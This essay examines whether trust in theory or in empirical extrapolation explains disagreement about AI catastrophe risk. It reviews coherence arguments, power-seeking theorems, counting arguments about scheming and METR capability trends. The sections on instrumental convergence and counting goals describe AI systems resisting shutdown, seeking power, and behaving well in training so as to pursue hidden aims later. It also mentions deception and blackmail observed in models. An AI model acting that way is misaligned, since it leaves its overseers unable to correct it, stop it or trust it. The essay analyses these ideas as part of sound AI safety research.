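# Trust in Theoretical Argument and Trust in Empirical Extrapolation as an Explanation of AI Risk Positions

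## The disputed questions about AI risk and the proposed explanation

Researchers, forecasters and company executives disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, has put the odds that a superintelligence (an AI smarter than all of humanity together) would kill everyone at 99.5 per cent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that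 people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

Numbers like Yudkowsky's and Carlsmith's are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The two measure slightly different things, since Yudkowsky's seems to be conditional on someone building a superintelligence, while Carlsmith's includes the possibility that nobody does so before 2070. This difference probably doesn't account for most of the gap between them.

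Differing values don't seem to explain the disagreement either. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collected the arguments that optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and causal models, and less in their moral values. Both sides would consider extinction a disaster, but they disagree about whether it will happen.

### Six cruxes

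A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question, here the risk of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's report divides the case for concern into six premises, from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to the claim that their disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and gives a credence for each. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the same argument slightly differently, with separate claims for timing, for whether AI systems will pursue goals, and for whether they will know that they are AI systems. The main cruxes are listed below in plain words, with a little added from the wider debate.

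1. How soon will AI surpass people at most intellectual work? Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that it might be only one or two years away, or considerably longer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically.
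2. How abruptly will it happen? If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, several years of progress might fit into a few months. Amodei thinks this feedback loop has already started. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the technology to keep its effects gradual, however fast the technology itself improves.
3. Will AI have goals of its own? What matters here is whether a system pursues some outcome consistently over long periods, or only carries out the separate tasks that people give it.
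4. Will those goals be dangerous by default, that is, unless developers take special trouble to prevent it? Someone can answer yes to the third question and no to this one.
5. Will the methods that align present models keep working? To align a model is to make it pursue what its developers intend. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares the possible difficulty of the task to building a steam engine, to the Apollo programme, and to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Its author sees little evidence so far that would rule out the Apollo level.
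6. Will society react in time? Narayanan and Kapoor hold that harm comes when people deploy AI, later than when they develop it, which gives governments and institutions many chances to step in. Yudkowsky and Soares think safety research lags so far behind that the only reasonable course is to stop trying to build superintelligence.

Not everyone would accept this list. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario of imminent superintelligence, treats self-improving AI as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it, because in their view the external obstacles would remain even if AI could improve itself. They remark that Alexander's cruxes are quite different from theirs.

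Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 combinations of answers, but people's answers tend to cluster. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sorts AI experts into those who picture AI as a controllable tool and those who picture it as an uncontrollable agent. Some of the clustering is logical, since a person who expects an abrupt change will naturally doubt that society can react in time. Other pairs of answers have no such link. The date on which AI overtakes people, for instance, is little evidence of whether its goals will be harmless.

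Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and their arguments about safety hardly overlap, so a reader may coherently accept one set and reject the other. But they also describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" in which assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence and tools of reasoning reinforce one another. Samuel, who trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its rival, reports that she could not keep both stories about AI in view together. She compares them to the drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck but never both. If the arguments can be accepted separately and people still hold them in bundles, then something other than the arguments may link them, such as the tools of reasoning.

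### Two methods

Nobody can observe the AI systems of the future, so every answer to the six questions rests on an inference from something else.

A theoretical argument infers future AI behaviour from general principles about agents, optimization or training, and relies little on observed systems. It often starts from an idealized agent, a simplified reasoner that has consistent preferences and always takes the action it expects to serve them best. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the best-known example, which requires no measurements. Whether such an agent wants to prove theorems, run a factory or cure a disease, it will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Power is therefore useful to agents with very different goals, a thesis called instrumental convergence, so we should expect many capable AI systems to seek it. The argument also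 bears on how hard alignment will be, since its defenders say that useful goals for which power has no value are difficult to find.

Empirical extrapolation infers future AI behaviour from measured trends or from the observed behaviour of existing systems. Amodei uses it to forecast when AI will overtake people. He notes that three years earlier AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic, that its abilities have since grown smoothly, and that the underlying trend has held for about a decade. He concludes that if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

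Forecasters who distrust theory also use reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Grouping AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity suggests slow adoption and no extinction. Amodei's trend line is also based on past data but leads to very different expectations, so a preference for data over theory does not by itself make anyone an optimist.

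When theoretical arguments conflict with extrapolation or reference classes, people have to decide how much weight to give each. A person's trust in theory is the weight they give the theoretical arguments in those cases.

### Engineering and Philosophy

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave this contrast its most widely used names in January 2022, at the start of a series of blog posts on the risks of future systems. He called the two approaches Engineering and Philosophy. (The second label refers to a style of thinking about AI, and plenty of academic philosophers do not share it.)

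In his account, the Engineering approach starts with existing and past systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to grow. He adds in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that this approach predicts the future by extending empirical trends, and that most machine learning (ML) researchers favour it. The Philosophy approach starts with the limit of very advanced systems. Its adherents are willing to reason about abstractions without knowing many details, and they take seriously thought experiments that no current system could act out. His example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that sacrifices everything else to make paperclips.

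Engineers and philosophers both consider misaligned objectives an important problem that will probably get worse, but for different reasons. Engineers believe this because of cases such as Facebook's recommendation system, while philosophers believe it because of conceptual arguments like those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Philosophers are also more confident that the problem could threaten humanity's existence. The two groups disagree more about reliability in unfamiliar situations. Philosophers see the errors of self-driving cars as a temporary problem that more training data will fix, and they worry more about settings in which humans could not supply the right data even in principle.

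Steinhardt also says that strong adherents of Engineering tend to think Philosophy is confused and ungrounded, while strong adherents of Philosophy tend to think most Engineering work is misguided, or at best irrelevant to long-term safety. He bases this on his own experience in the field and offers no survey or count, but he is not a partisan of either camp. He began mostly on the Engineering side and came to believe that most machine-learning researchers seriously underrate Philosophy, partly because scaling systems up had repeatedly produced behaviour that past trends did not predict. He also thinks that Philosophy underrates data and that neither approach is satisfactory.

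He then put numbers on his position in *Anchor Weights for ML*, giving current machine-learning systems a weight of 4 as a guide to future ones, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2, and evolution, the economy, humans and a few other comparisons small weights. He thinks it is defensible to reverse the ratio between current systems and thought experiments, but not to hold a ratio of five to one in either direction, as many people seem to him to do implicitly. Answering a reader of the earlier post, he put the default among machine-learning researchers at 95 per cent empiricism and 5 per cent philosophy, and his own balance at 70 to 30, "since I love data".

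Steinhardt gives arguments for avoiding the extremes, but he attributes his own position within the range he thinks reasonable to personal preference.

Later writers have expressed the Engineering attitude more sharply. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book with a title like Yudkowsky and Soares's should be full of evidence for its claim but isn't. Amodei says that the pessimists have mistaken a vague conceptual argument with many hidden assumptions for a proof, and that more than ten years of dealing with the messiness of real AI systems have made him sceptical of overly theoretical thinking. This distrust of theory has changed his reasons for worrying and made him less certain, but he still considers misalignment a real risk because developers have already seen deception, blackmail and other strange behaviour in their models. He denies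 that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable.

### James on temperament

People suspected that intellectual disputes begin in something other than argument long before AI. In *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher and psychologist William James called the history of philosophy largely a clash of human temperaments. He contrasted the empiricist, who loves facts in all their variety, with the rationalist, who is devoted to abstract principles. He thought a philosopher's temperament biases him more strongly than any of his stated premises, by influencing how he weighs the evidence. Because nobody accepts temperament as a reason, philosophers offer only impersonal reasons in public, and "the potentest of all our premises is never mentioned". James also observed that each type has a low opinion of the other, much as Steinhardt later reported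 of his two camps.

James hedged this claim more than people usually remember. He said that everyone needs both facts and principles, so people differ in which they emphasize. He thought most people are mixtures with no very definite intellectual temperament, and some simply adopt the beliefs of whichever philosopher around them is most impressive. He conceded that his picture was "monstrously over-simplified" but insisted that it was literally true.

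One part of James's scheme fits the AI debate badly. He described rationalists as optimistic and empiricists as pessimistic, but the most confident pessimists about AI are the people who rely most on principles. If there is a lasting difference in temperament, its link to optimism or pessimism must depend on the subject and on what the theories of the time predict.

### The hypothesis as three claims

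Applied to AI, the idea is that differences in how much people trust theory explain much of the clustering in their answers. It contains three claims, and each can be true even if the next is false.

1. People differ stably in their trust in theory.
2. This difference causes their answers to many of the cruxes.
3. The difference is either a defensible prior or an unexamined commitment.

"Stably" in the first claim means that a person who leans towards theory on one question also does so on others, and still does a few years later. People may not be this consistent. One reader of Steinhardt's weights replied that he could not give his own without a more specific question, because future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. If most people are like that reader, trust in theory is a series of separate judgements, not a general trait that could explain their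 positions on AI risk. Steinhardt answered that some people would strongly disagree with his list even in the abstract, which is a reason to look for the trait but not proof that it exists.

Even if the trait exists, it might not affect what people believe about AI. Two researchers could have a lasting difference in their fondness for abstract argument and still take their views on all six cruxes from their colleagues, as James thought some people did in philosophy. What people have read might matter more than how they reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* links unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts to lower concern. The causation could also be reversed, if people who already fear AI come to admire the arguments that justify their fear. In any of these cases, trust in theory could correlate with people's answers without causing them.

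The third claim concerns justification. A prior is a degree of belief that someone holds before considering the evidence. Here it would be how much someone trusts each method before seeing how well either one predicts AI. Even if trust in theory does drive people's answers, that trust need not be a prior. Amodei presents his scepticism as a lesson from experience, and if he is right about himself, it is a conclusion that further experience could overturn. The two halves of the claim are also compatible, since a person may hold a reasonable prior without ever having asked where it came from.

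## Arguments from idealized agents

Three theoretical arguments recur in the case for expecting AI to have dangerous goals. They concern the consistency of an agent's preferences, the usefulness of power, and the number of different goals that a trained system might end up with. Each starts from a result about a simplified model, and the results are mostly sound. To reach a conclusion about real AI, each also needs a bridging premise, which is that the result also holds for the systems people will build. The mathematics below doesn't establish these premises, so a reader can accept nearly all of it and still reject the conclusions.

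### Coherence

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays $1 to exchange A for C, $1 to exchange C for B, and $1 to exchange B for A. It then has its original item back and is $3 poorer. A trader can repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent runs out of money.

Coherence requires more than avoiding such circles. An agent maximizes expected utility if it assigns a number to every outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description if and only if they satisfy four axioms about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities.

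- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

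In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) reconstructs the argument that AI safety writers have based on this material.

1. Any agent whose preferences do not fit the expected-utility description is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
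3. So sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximized expected utility.

Writers who use the argument typically add that such systems will look goal-directed, seek power and resources, and resist being shut down.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion is too weak to support those additions. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history. For any policy, let U(h, a) equal 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it even once collects less in total, so the agent that follows it maximizes U. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches at random moments is therefore an expected-utility maximizer, but nobody would expect it to gather resources.

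Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but thinks Shah draws too much from it, because a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out any other. She also points out that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits it. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for no more than the $5 membership offered. An observer could describe the program as wanting that exact sequence of purchases, but if it wants its owner to have both a gym and money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then the program and its makers both have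 a reason to change it. Grace guesses that such changes usually make a system waste less and pursue its existing aims more forcefully, and that they rarely produce anything like the twitching robot.

She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure might not affect a system with nothing like preferences inside it, except through its makers and competitors.

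Thornley disputes the first premise and argues that none of the theorems cited in its support establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, links the axioms to expected utility but doesn't mention dominated strategies, so a separate argument must show that an agent who breaks an axiom will pursue a dominated strategy. Thornley thinks this argument fails for the completeness axiom.

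Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which differs from exact indifference because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. An agent with a preferential gap could lose a dollar by swapping the egg and a dollar for the album, then swapping the album for the egg alone. It can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent never has to act against its preferences to follow this rule if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent avoids every money pump for completeness and still doesn't maximize expected utility.

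One critic commented on the post that completeness seems a reasonable assumption, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system that lacks it without being obviously stupid. The critic added that an AI could violate the axioms in some tiny respect that never matters, and that hardly anyone had claimed otherwise. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim than the critic supposed, namely that every agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. The critic may still be right about what useful AI systems will be like, but that is a prediction about engineering that doesn't follow from any theorem.

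The bridging premise is that a real AI's preferences will be about outcomes in the world, and that something will push those preferences towards consistency. In reply to Shah, Yudkowsky supported this premise by arguing that if developers train an AI in almost any environment where later outcomes are graded, strategies that run in circles will get worse grades. He thinks natural selection worked on animals in the same way. The argument is sensible, but it depends on how developers train their systems. In one example from the debate, teenagers in a class play a pretend stock market and care only about making prices show their favourite numbers, so they pass up easy profits indefinitely. An opponent answered that these players would soon run out of money, and that players who wanted money would then dominate the market. Which side is right depends on whether players who go broke have to leave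 the game.

Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he denies that the theorems show this. Researchers have since begun to measure how coherent the preferences of real models are.

### Instrumental convergence and the power-seeking theorems

Steve Omohundro used the expected-utility theorem in 2008 as a step towards the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that a system without exploitable weaknesses would act on a utility function and that, whatever the function was, the system would have drives to improve itself, keep that function unchanged, protect itself and acquire resources. He thought that even a chess-playing robot would resist its owner's attempts to switch it off unless its designers took special care. Nick Bostrom later named the thesis and gave a similar list. The thesis rests on two premises. The first is that an advanced AI will take the actions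 it expects to serve its final goal best. The second is that, for most final goals, it does better if it stays on, keeps the same goal and has more resources. If both are true, it will probably try to secure these things even against people who want to stop it.

"Most" in the second premise is vague, and in 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that make it precise. A small example shows the main idea. In the example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. Each of the four states gets a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. An agent that always goes to the best state will therefore stay on with probability 3/4. If staying on led to n final states, the probability would be n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent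 for 99 states.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over the possible reward functions. If the rewards in the example are uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is worth 1/2 on average and the best of the three other states is worth 3/4, so staying on gives the agent more power.

The theorems can be stated without random draws. Four unequal rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on the shutdown state in 6 of them and on one of the other states in 18, so for every reward function that favours shutting down, three rearranged versions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that many environments in which an agent can lose the ability to act have similar symmetries, and that optimal behaviour in them tends to keep options open.

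Applying this to real AI assumes that the system will act roughly optimally for some reward function and that this function will be fairly typical of those counted. Neither assumption is obvious. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and if they succeeded in making an agent value shutdown on request above everything else, the probability that it stays on would be zero in the same model. The count also depends on how we describe the world. If we treat the other three states as a single state, "still running", and draw one reward for it, the probability of staying on falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

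The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the question in a paper on what he called instrumental divergence. He assumed that the agent's desires were random, which is about as favourable to Bostrom's view as an assumption can be, and asked which choices the agent would be more likely to make. He found a bias towards options that leave less to chance. (An uncertain option's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it tends to be middling and is less often the best of several.) He also found biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

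Gallow and Turner don't contradict each other on the mathematics, since the four-state example illustrates a bias towards having more choices later. Their results leave open how large the bias is in situations that matter, and whether the option that keeps choices open is also the one that harms people. A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that nobody expects AI goals to be random. Companies want systems that can complete long and difficult projects, and money, computing power and time help with nearly all of those. This seems to me a better argument than one from random desires, but it is less general because it starts from what companies want, which presumably includes systems they can turn off.

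Turner later rejected the use of his theorems to predict what trained systems will do. The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function, and he argued that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to a reward signal, doesn't generally produce such policies. The signal strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and the resulting network need not have reward as a goal or maximize it. One possible answer is that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had already extended the results in 2022 to decision procedures that are far from optimal, provided that changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. This answer still assumes that developers will choose settings typical of those counted, but developers try hard to choose untypical ones.

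### Counting goals

Turner's theorems count reward functions, while a looser and more influential argument counts the goals a system could have after training. In its general form, set out in *counting arguments in ai safety*, the argument is that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, it goes as follows.

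1. Many different goals would lead an AI to behave well in training.
2. Very few of them are the goal that the developers intended.
3. Training rewards behaviour, so it gives the intended goal no great advantage over the others.
4. So a trained AI probably has some goal that its developers did not intend.

The first premise is more plausible than it may sound, because an AI with almost any long-term aim might behave well to get through training and pursue the aim afterwards. AI safety researchers call such a system a schemer. In a report on scheming, Carlsmith distinguished two versions of the argument. In the strict version, one treats each goal that fits the training as about equally likely. In the hazy version, one says only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and no clear reason why training would avoid them all, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

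Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning gives an absurd result elsewhere in machine learning. A network that has learned to recognize the ten handwritten digits from labelled images can be tested on 100 new ones. The functions that fit the training images perfectly can label the new images in 10^100 different ways, only one of which is entirely correct. If all were equally likely, the network would get about 10 of the 100 new images right, no better than chance, and overfitting, in which a system learns its training examples but fails on new ones, would be nearly universal. In practice, ordinary networks get about 99 right.

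The third step is the counting argument's bridging premise, and this example shows how much it matters. Training strongly favours some of the functions that fit the data, apparently ones that are in some sense simple. Until we know which goals it favours, we can infer very little from the number of goals.

Defenders have made at least two replies. The first is that researchers spent years finding methods that avoid overfitting, so it is unfair to cite the success of those methods against someone who worries about a problem that nobody has solved yet. Someone who reasoned from the count before those methods existed would have been right to expect trouble. The second is that the preference for simplicity could make things worse, since "gain influence" may be a simpler goal than the intended one. Both replies abandon the strict count and rely instead on claims about what training favours, which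 researchers can partly test.

I think Belrose and Pope are right about the strict version, and even people who defend the hazy one tend to concede this. But "no evidence" is too strong for the hazy version. When two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, the training data cannot determine which one the system acquires. Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. It had learned an unintended goal that fitted its training, though this goal was close to the intended one rather than arbitrary, and varying the coin's position during training greatly reduced the problem. Carlsmith welcomed Belrose and Pope's criticism, saying that the theoretical arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention and that he regards experiments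 as the most promising source of evidence.

### Ngo asks for predictions

Richard Ngo, who then worked at the AI company OpenAI, debated these matters with Yudkowsky in September 2021, in a series of text chats that Soares moderated. The participants disagreed less about any theorem than about how much trust a theory of this kind can earn. (Yudkowsky asked people who summarize the chats not to present any one reply as his main argument, because what he argues depends on where the other person is stuck.)

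In Ngo and Yudkowsky's first conversation, Ngo suggested that an AI might become far better than humans at proving theorems without having any goals in the real world. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was underestimating how much proving theorems has in common with getting things done in the world. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars, which are such similar skills that nobody can make a system good at the first and incapable of the second. He believed that the patterns behind really deep problem-solving are shared in a similar way. He also said that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out", and allowed that a system might prove a hard theorem by combining a vast number of shallow patterns.

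Ngo and Yudkowsky's second conversation began with Yudkowsky's older theory that an AI able to improve itself would do so very quickly. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had paid too much attention to this powerful abstraction and had missed how far AI could advance in other ways. Yudkowsky agreed that the rise of deep learning had surprised him, but denied that it refuted the theory, saying that other things were also true and had happened first. He distinguished a wrong argument about the right subject from a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that if an argument depends on the unspoken premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, then applying it to the wrong subject makes the argument itself incorrect. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and added that he had learned to say such premises out loud.

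This unspoken premise is a bridging premise, and Ngo thought Yudkowsky's warnings about expected utility relied on a similar one. So he asked what successful advance predictions people had made with expected utility theory. He thought a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can check yet should also help people understand things they can check now.

Yudkowsky said that this doesn't happen much, because common sense already covers the theory's obvious predictions. He offered some anyway. People want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and try to get what they want through the events they think likely. If a regulation prevents someone from making money in one way, that person will look for another. He compared the demand to dismissing evolutionary psychology because everybody already knew that people enjoy sex. That fact still favours the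 theory, since without evolution organisms would have no reason to want things connected with reproduction rather than, say, with rolling down hills. He also pointed to the Apollo programme. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, yet humans reached the moon, which he considered deep evidence that a simple structure of goal-pursuit carries over to new problems.

Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is some evidence for a theory. But he thought people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they already have, and that advance predictions are just about the only reliable protection against this mistake. Yudkowsky answered that we have only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans. He said the alternative to reasoning carefully about both is to profess humility and then rely on some other theory without admitting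 it. Ngo thought the shortage of examples made the absence of successful predictions more worrying.

They also tried to agree on what a deep theory should provide. Yudkowsky asked what novel prediction had ever come from the notion of probability, and Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he should then be able to count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for his theory, which he thought would be too easy a claim to make. Ngo accepted that these were predictions of the theory but found them shallow.

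Soares, trying to summarize, suspected that Yudkowsky and Ngo had reached a "meta-crux", a disagreement about which conclusions a given set of observations justifies. He thought it might explain why Yudkowsky's probabilities were so much more concentrated than Ngo's. His suggestion is close to the hypothesis that trust in theory drives people's views of AI risk, but it was one moderator's impression of two people, both of whom were willing to argue from abstractions. Ngo said that he also opposed humble ignorance, though less strongly than Yudkowsky.

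### The comparison with thermodynamics

Yudkowsky claimed less confidence in expected utility than in thermodynamics. If the question were one of thermodynamics, he said, he would call the proposal a perpetual motion machine and the debate would be over. On expected utility, he compared himself to a person lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks, without the confidence that a map would give.

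Some readers who sided with him took the comparison further than he had. One wrote that if he saw an engine that seemed to exceed the theoretical limit on efficiency, he would look for a hidden energy source before doubting the theory. Another noted that the conservation of energy follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics, so anyone who understands the derivation can no longer coherently imagine our universe without it. On this view, if a theory is good enough, a record of predictions is almost redundant, because one can see directly why the theory must hold.

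It is hard to know where the theory applies. Another reader pointed out that the limit on efficiency holds for heat engines. Engineers can tell whether something is a heat engine, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a neural network is an expected-utility maximizer in the sense that matters. Everything is one in the sense that Shah's construction uses. Ngo made a similar point after the chats. Being asked how expected utility is wrong about AI felt to him a little like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money flows and markets can be turbulent. He admitted that the analogy was exaggerated, because he thought there was something important in Yudkowsky's abstraction. He wanted advance predictions to help tell a well-defined theory from an evocative metaphor.

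Yudkowsky thought that this still confused two sorts of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers could use it to predict an unknown planet, Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, and nobody should expect it to yield predictions of that kind. He said the proper question is how we know that a particular thing in the world comes close to the abstraction. I think he was right, and that the whole argument then depends on the bridging premise. Ngo answered that he couldn't begin to address Yudkowsky's question until somebody had defined the abstraction clearly enough.

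John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, answered the challenge with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B into A, which is useful because the relative amounts of A and B in its surroundings vary. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so it should suppress one of them. Utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. Wentworth predicted that, at a given moment, it should be possible to assign a value to every substance in the cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products. He also sketched a prediction for stores such as fat, whose value should be a weighted average of what they would be worth in the environments the organism might soon face.

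Wentworth said he hadn't seen any data on whether this holds, so it was an advance prediction. He expected some exceptions, since cells also spend energy to hold a concentration steady or to react quickly. When a cell seems to waste energy, he expected biologists to find some function they had overlooked, and he said that failing to find one would count heavily against the theory. A sceptic in the discussion had worried that this fallback would protect the theory from any result. The worry seems only partly fair, because Wentworth named a result that would count against him. But biologists can usually think of some function for a puzzling process, so a clear refutation would be hard to get.

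If the prediction came true, it would show that natural selection removes waste from metabolism and that utility theory describes the result well. This would somewhat strengthen the case that optimization in general produces coherent behaviour. It would be much weaker evidence about whether training gives a neural network goals about the distant future, because a bacterium fits the theory without having such goals.

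### Who has to prove what

After the chats, one reader argued that Ngo was looking for a shortcut by complaining in general terms about missing predictions. If he doubted that expected utility theory applies to advanced AI, he should identify a specific difference between AI and the cases where the theory works, and show that it undermines the conclusion. Ngo thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because someone who accepts a grand theory of AI until a critic refutes it in detail must also accept theories that explain AI through capitalism, symbolic logic or cultural evolution, whose supporters can accommodate most counterexamples too. Another reader suggested that a person with a good record should trust strong intuitions of this kind. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own, but he was asking what other people should believe if they don't have time to acquire the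 same intuitions.

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares don't state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could falsify. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deliberately place the burden of proof on sceptics by asking how humanity might survive. They identify four ways: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough, governments ban the research, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They argue that each faces serious difficulties, and that sceptics who call the disaster scenarios speculative are also relying on speculation.

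This is a useful corrective, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. In their model, humanity perishes only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of that outcome is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each is 50 per cent, the result is 1/16, or about 6 per cent. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises in the same way. Asking the sceptic to speak first might lead people to choose different numbers, but it gives them no new evidence about what the numbers should be.

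Yudkowsky also complained that people apply the demand for predictions selectively. Ngo had asked for his view of an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which argues that AI progress will be comparatively gradual. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed advance predictions from the theories in that essay too. He said much of the essay explains why those theories shouldn't have to fit even the known history of human evolution.

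## Extrapolation from present AI systems

Yudkowsky's complaint about selective demands is partly justified, because extrapolation also needs a connecting premise, namely that a regularity in the systems people have studied will hold in systems that nobody has built. How safe this assumption is depends on the regularity, and "extrapolation" covers at least three different inferences. Some people extend a trend in what AI can do. Some assume that AI systems that behave well now will keep behaving well. Others expect AI to spread, and society to adjust to it, at about the speed of earlier technologies.

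These inferences can move a person's view of the risk in opposite directions. The capability trend suggests that AI will overtake people soon, which alarms anyone who doubts that alignment will keep up. The good behaviour of present models is reassuring even if AI does overtake people soon. The usual pace of change reassures Narayanan and Kapoor but worries other people, because it applies to governments as well as companies.

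### Trends in capability

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the AI completes 50 per cent of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The researchers estimate the human time for each task, then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each AI that gives its probability of success at each task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

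If a model has a horizon of eight hours and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, its odds are 1 to 1 on eight-hour tasks, 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on two-hour tasks. It therefore still fails one in five two-hour tasks.

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete measured by how long they take people, was doubling every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) updated the measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 each year at the older rate and 10 at the newer one. Going from a 40-hour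 week to a 2,000-hour working year takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one.

The data don't determine which rate to use. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, but that in January she had forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The measurements are also imprecise for the most capable models. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test set contained few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought the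 model was roughly on trend.

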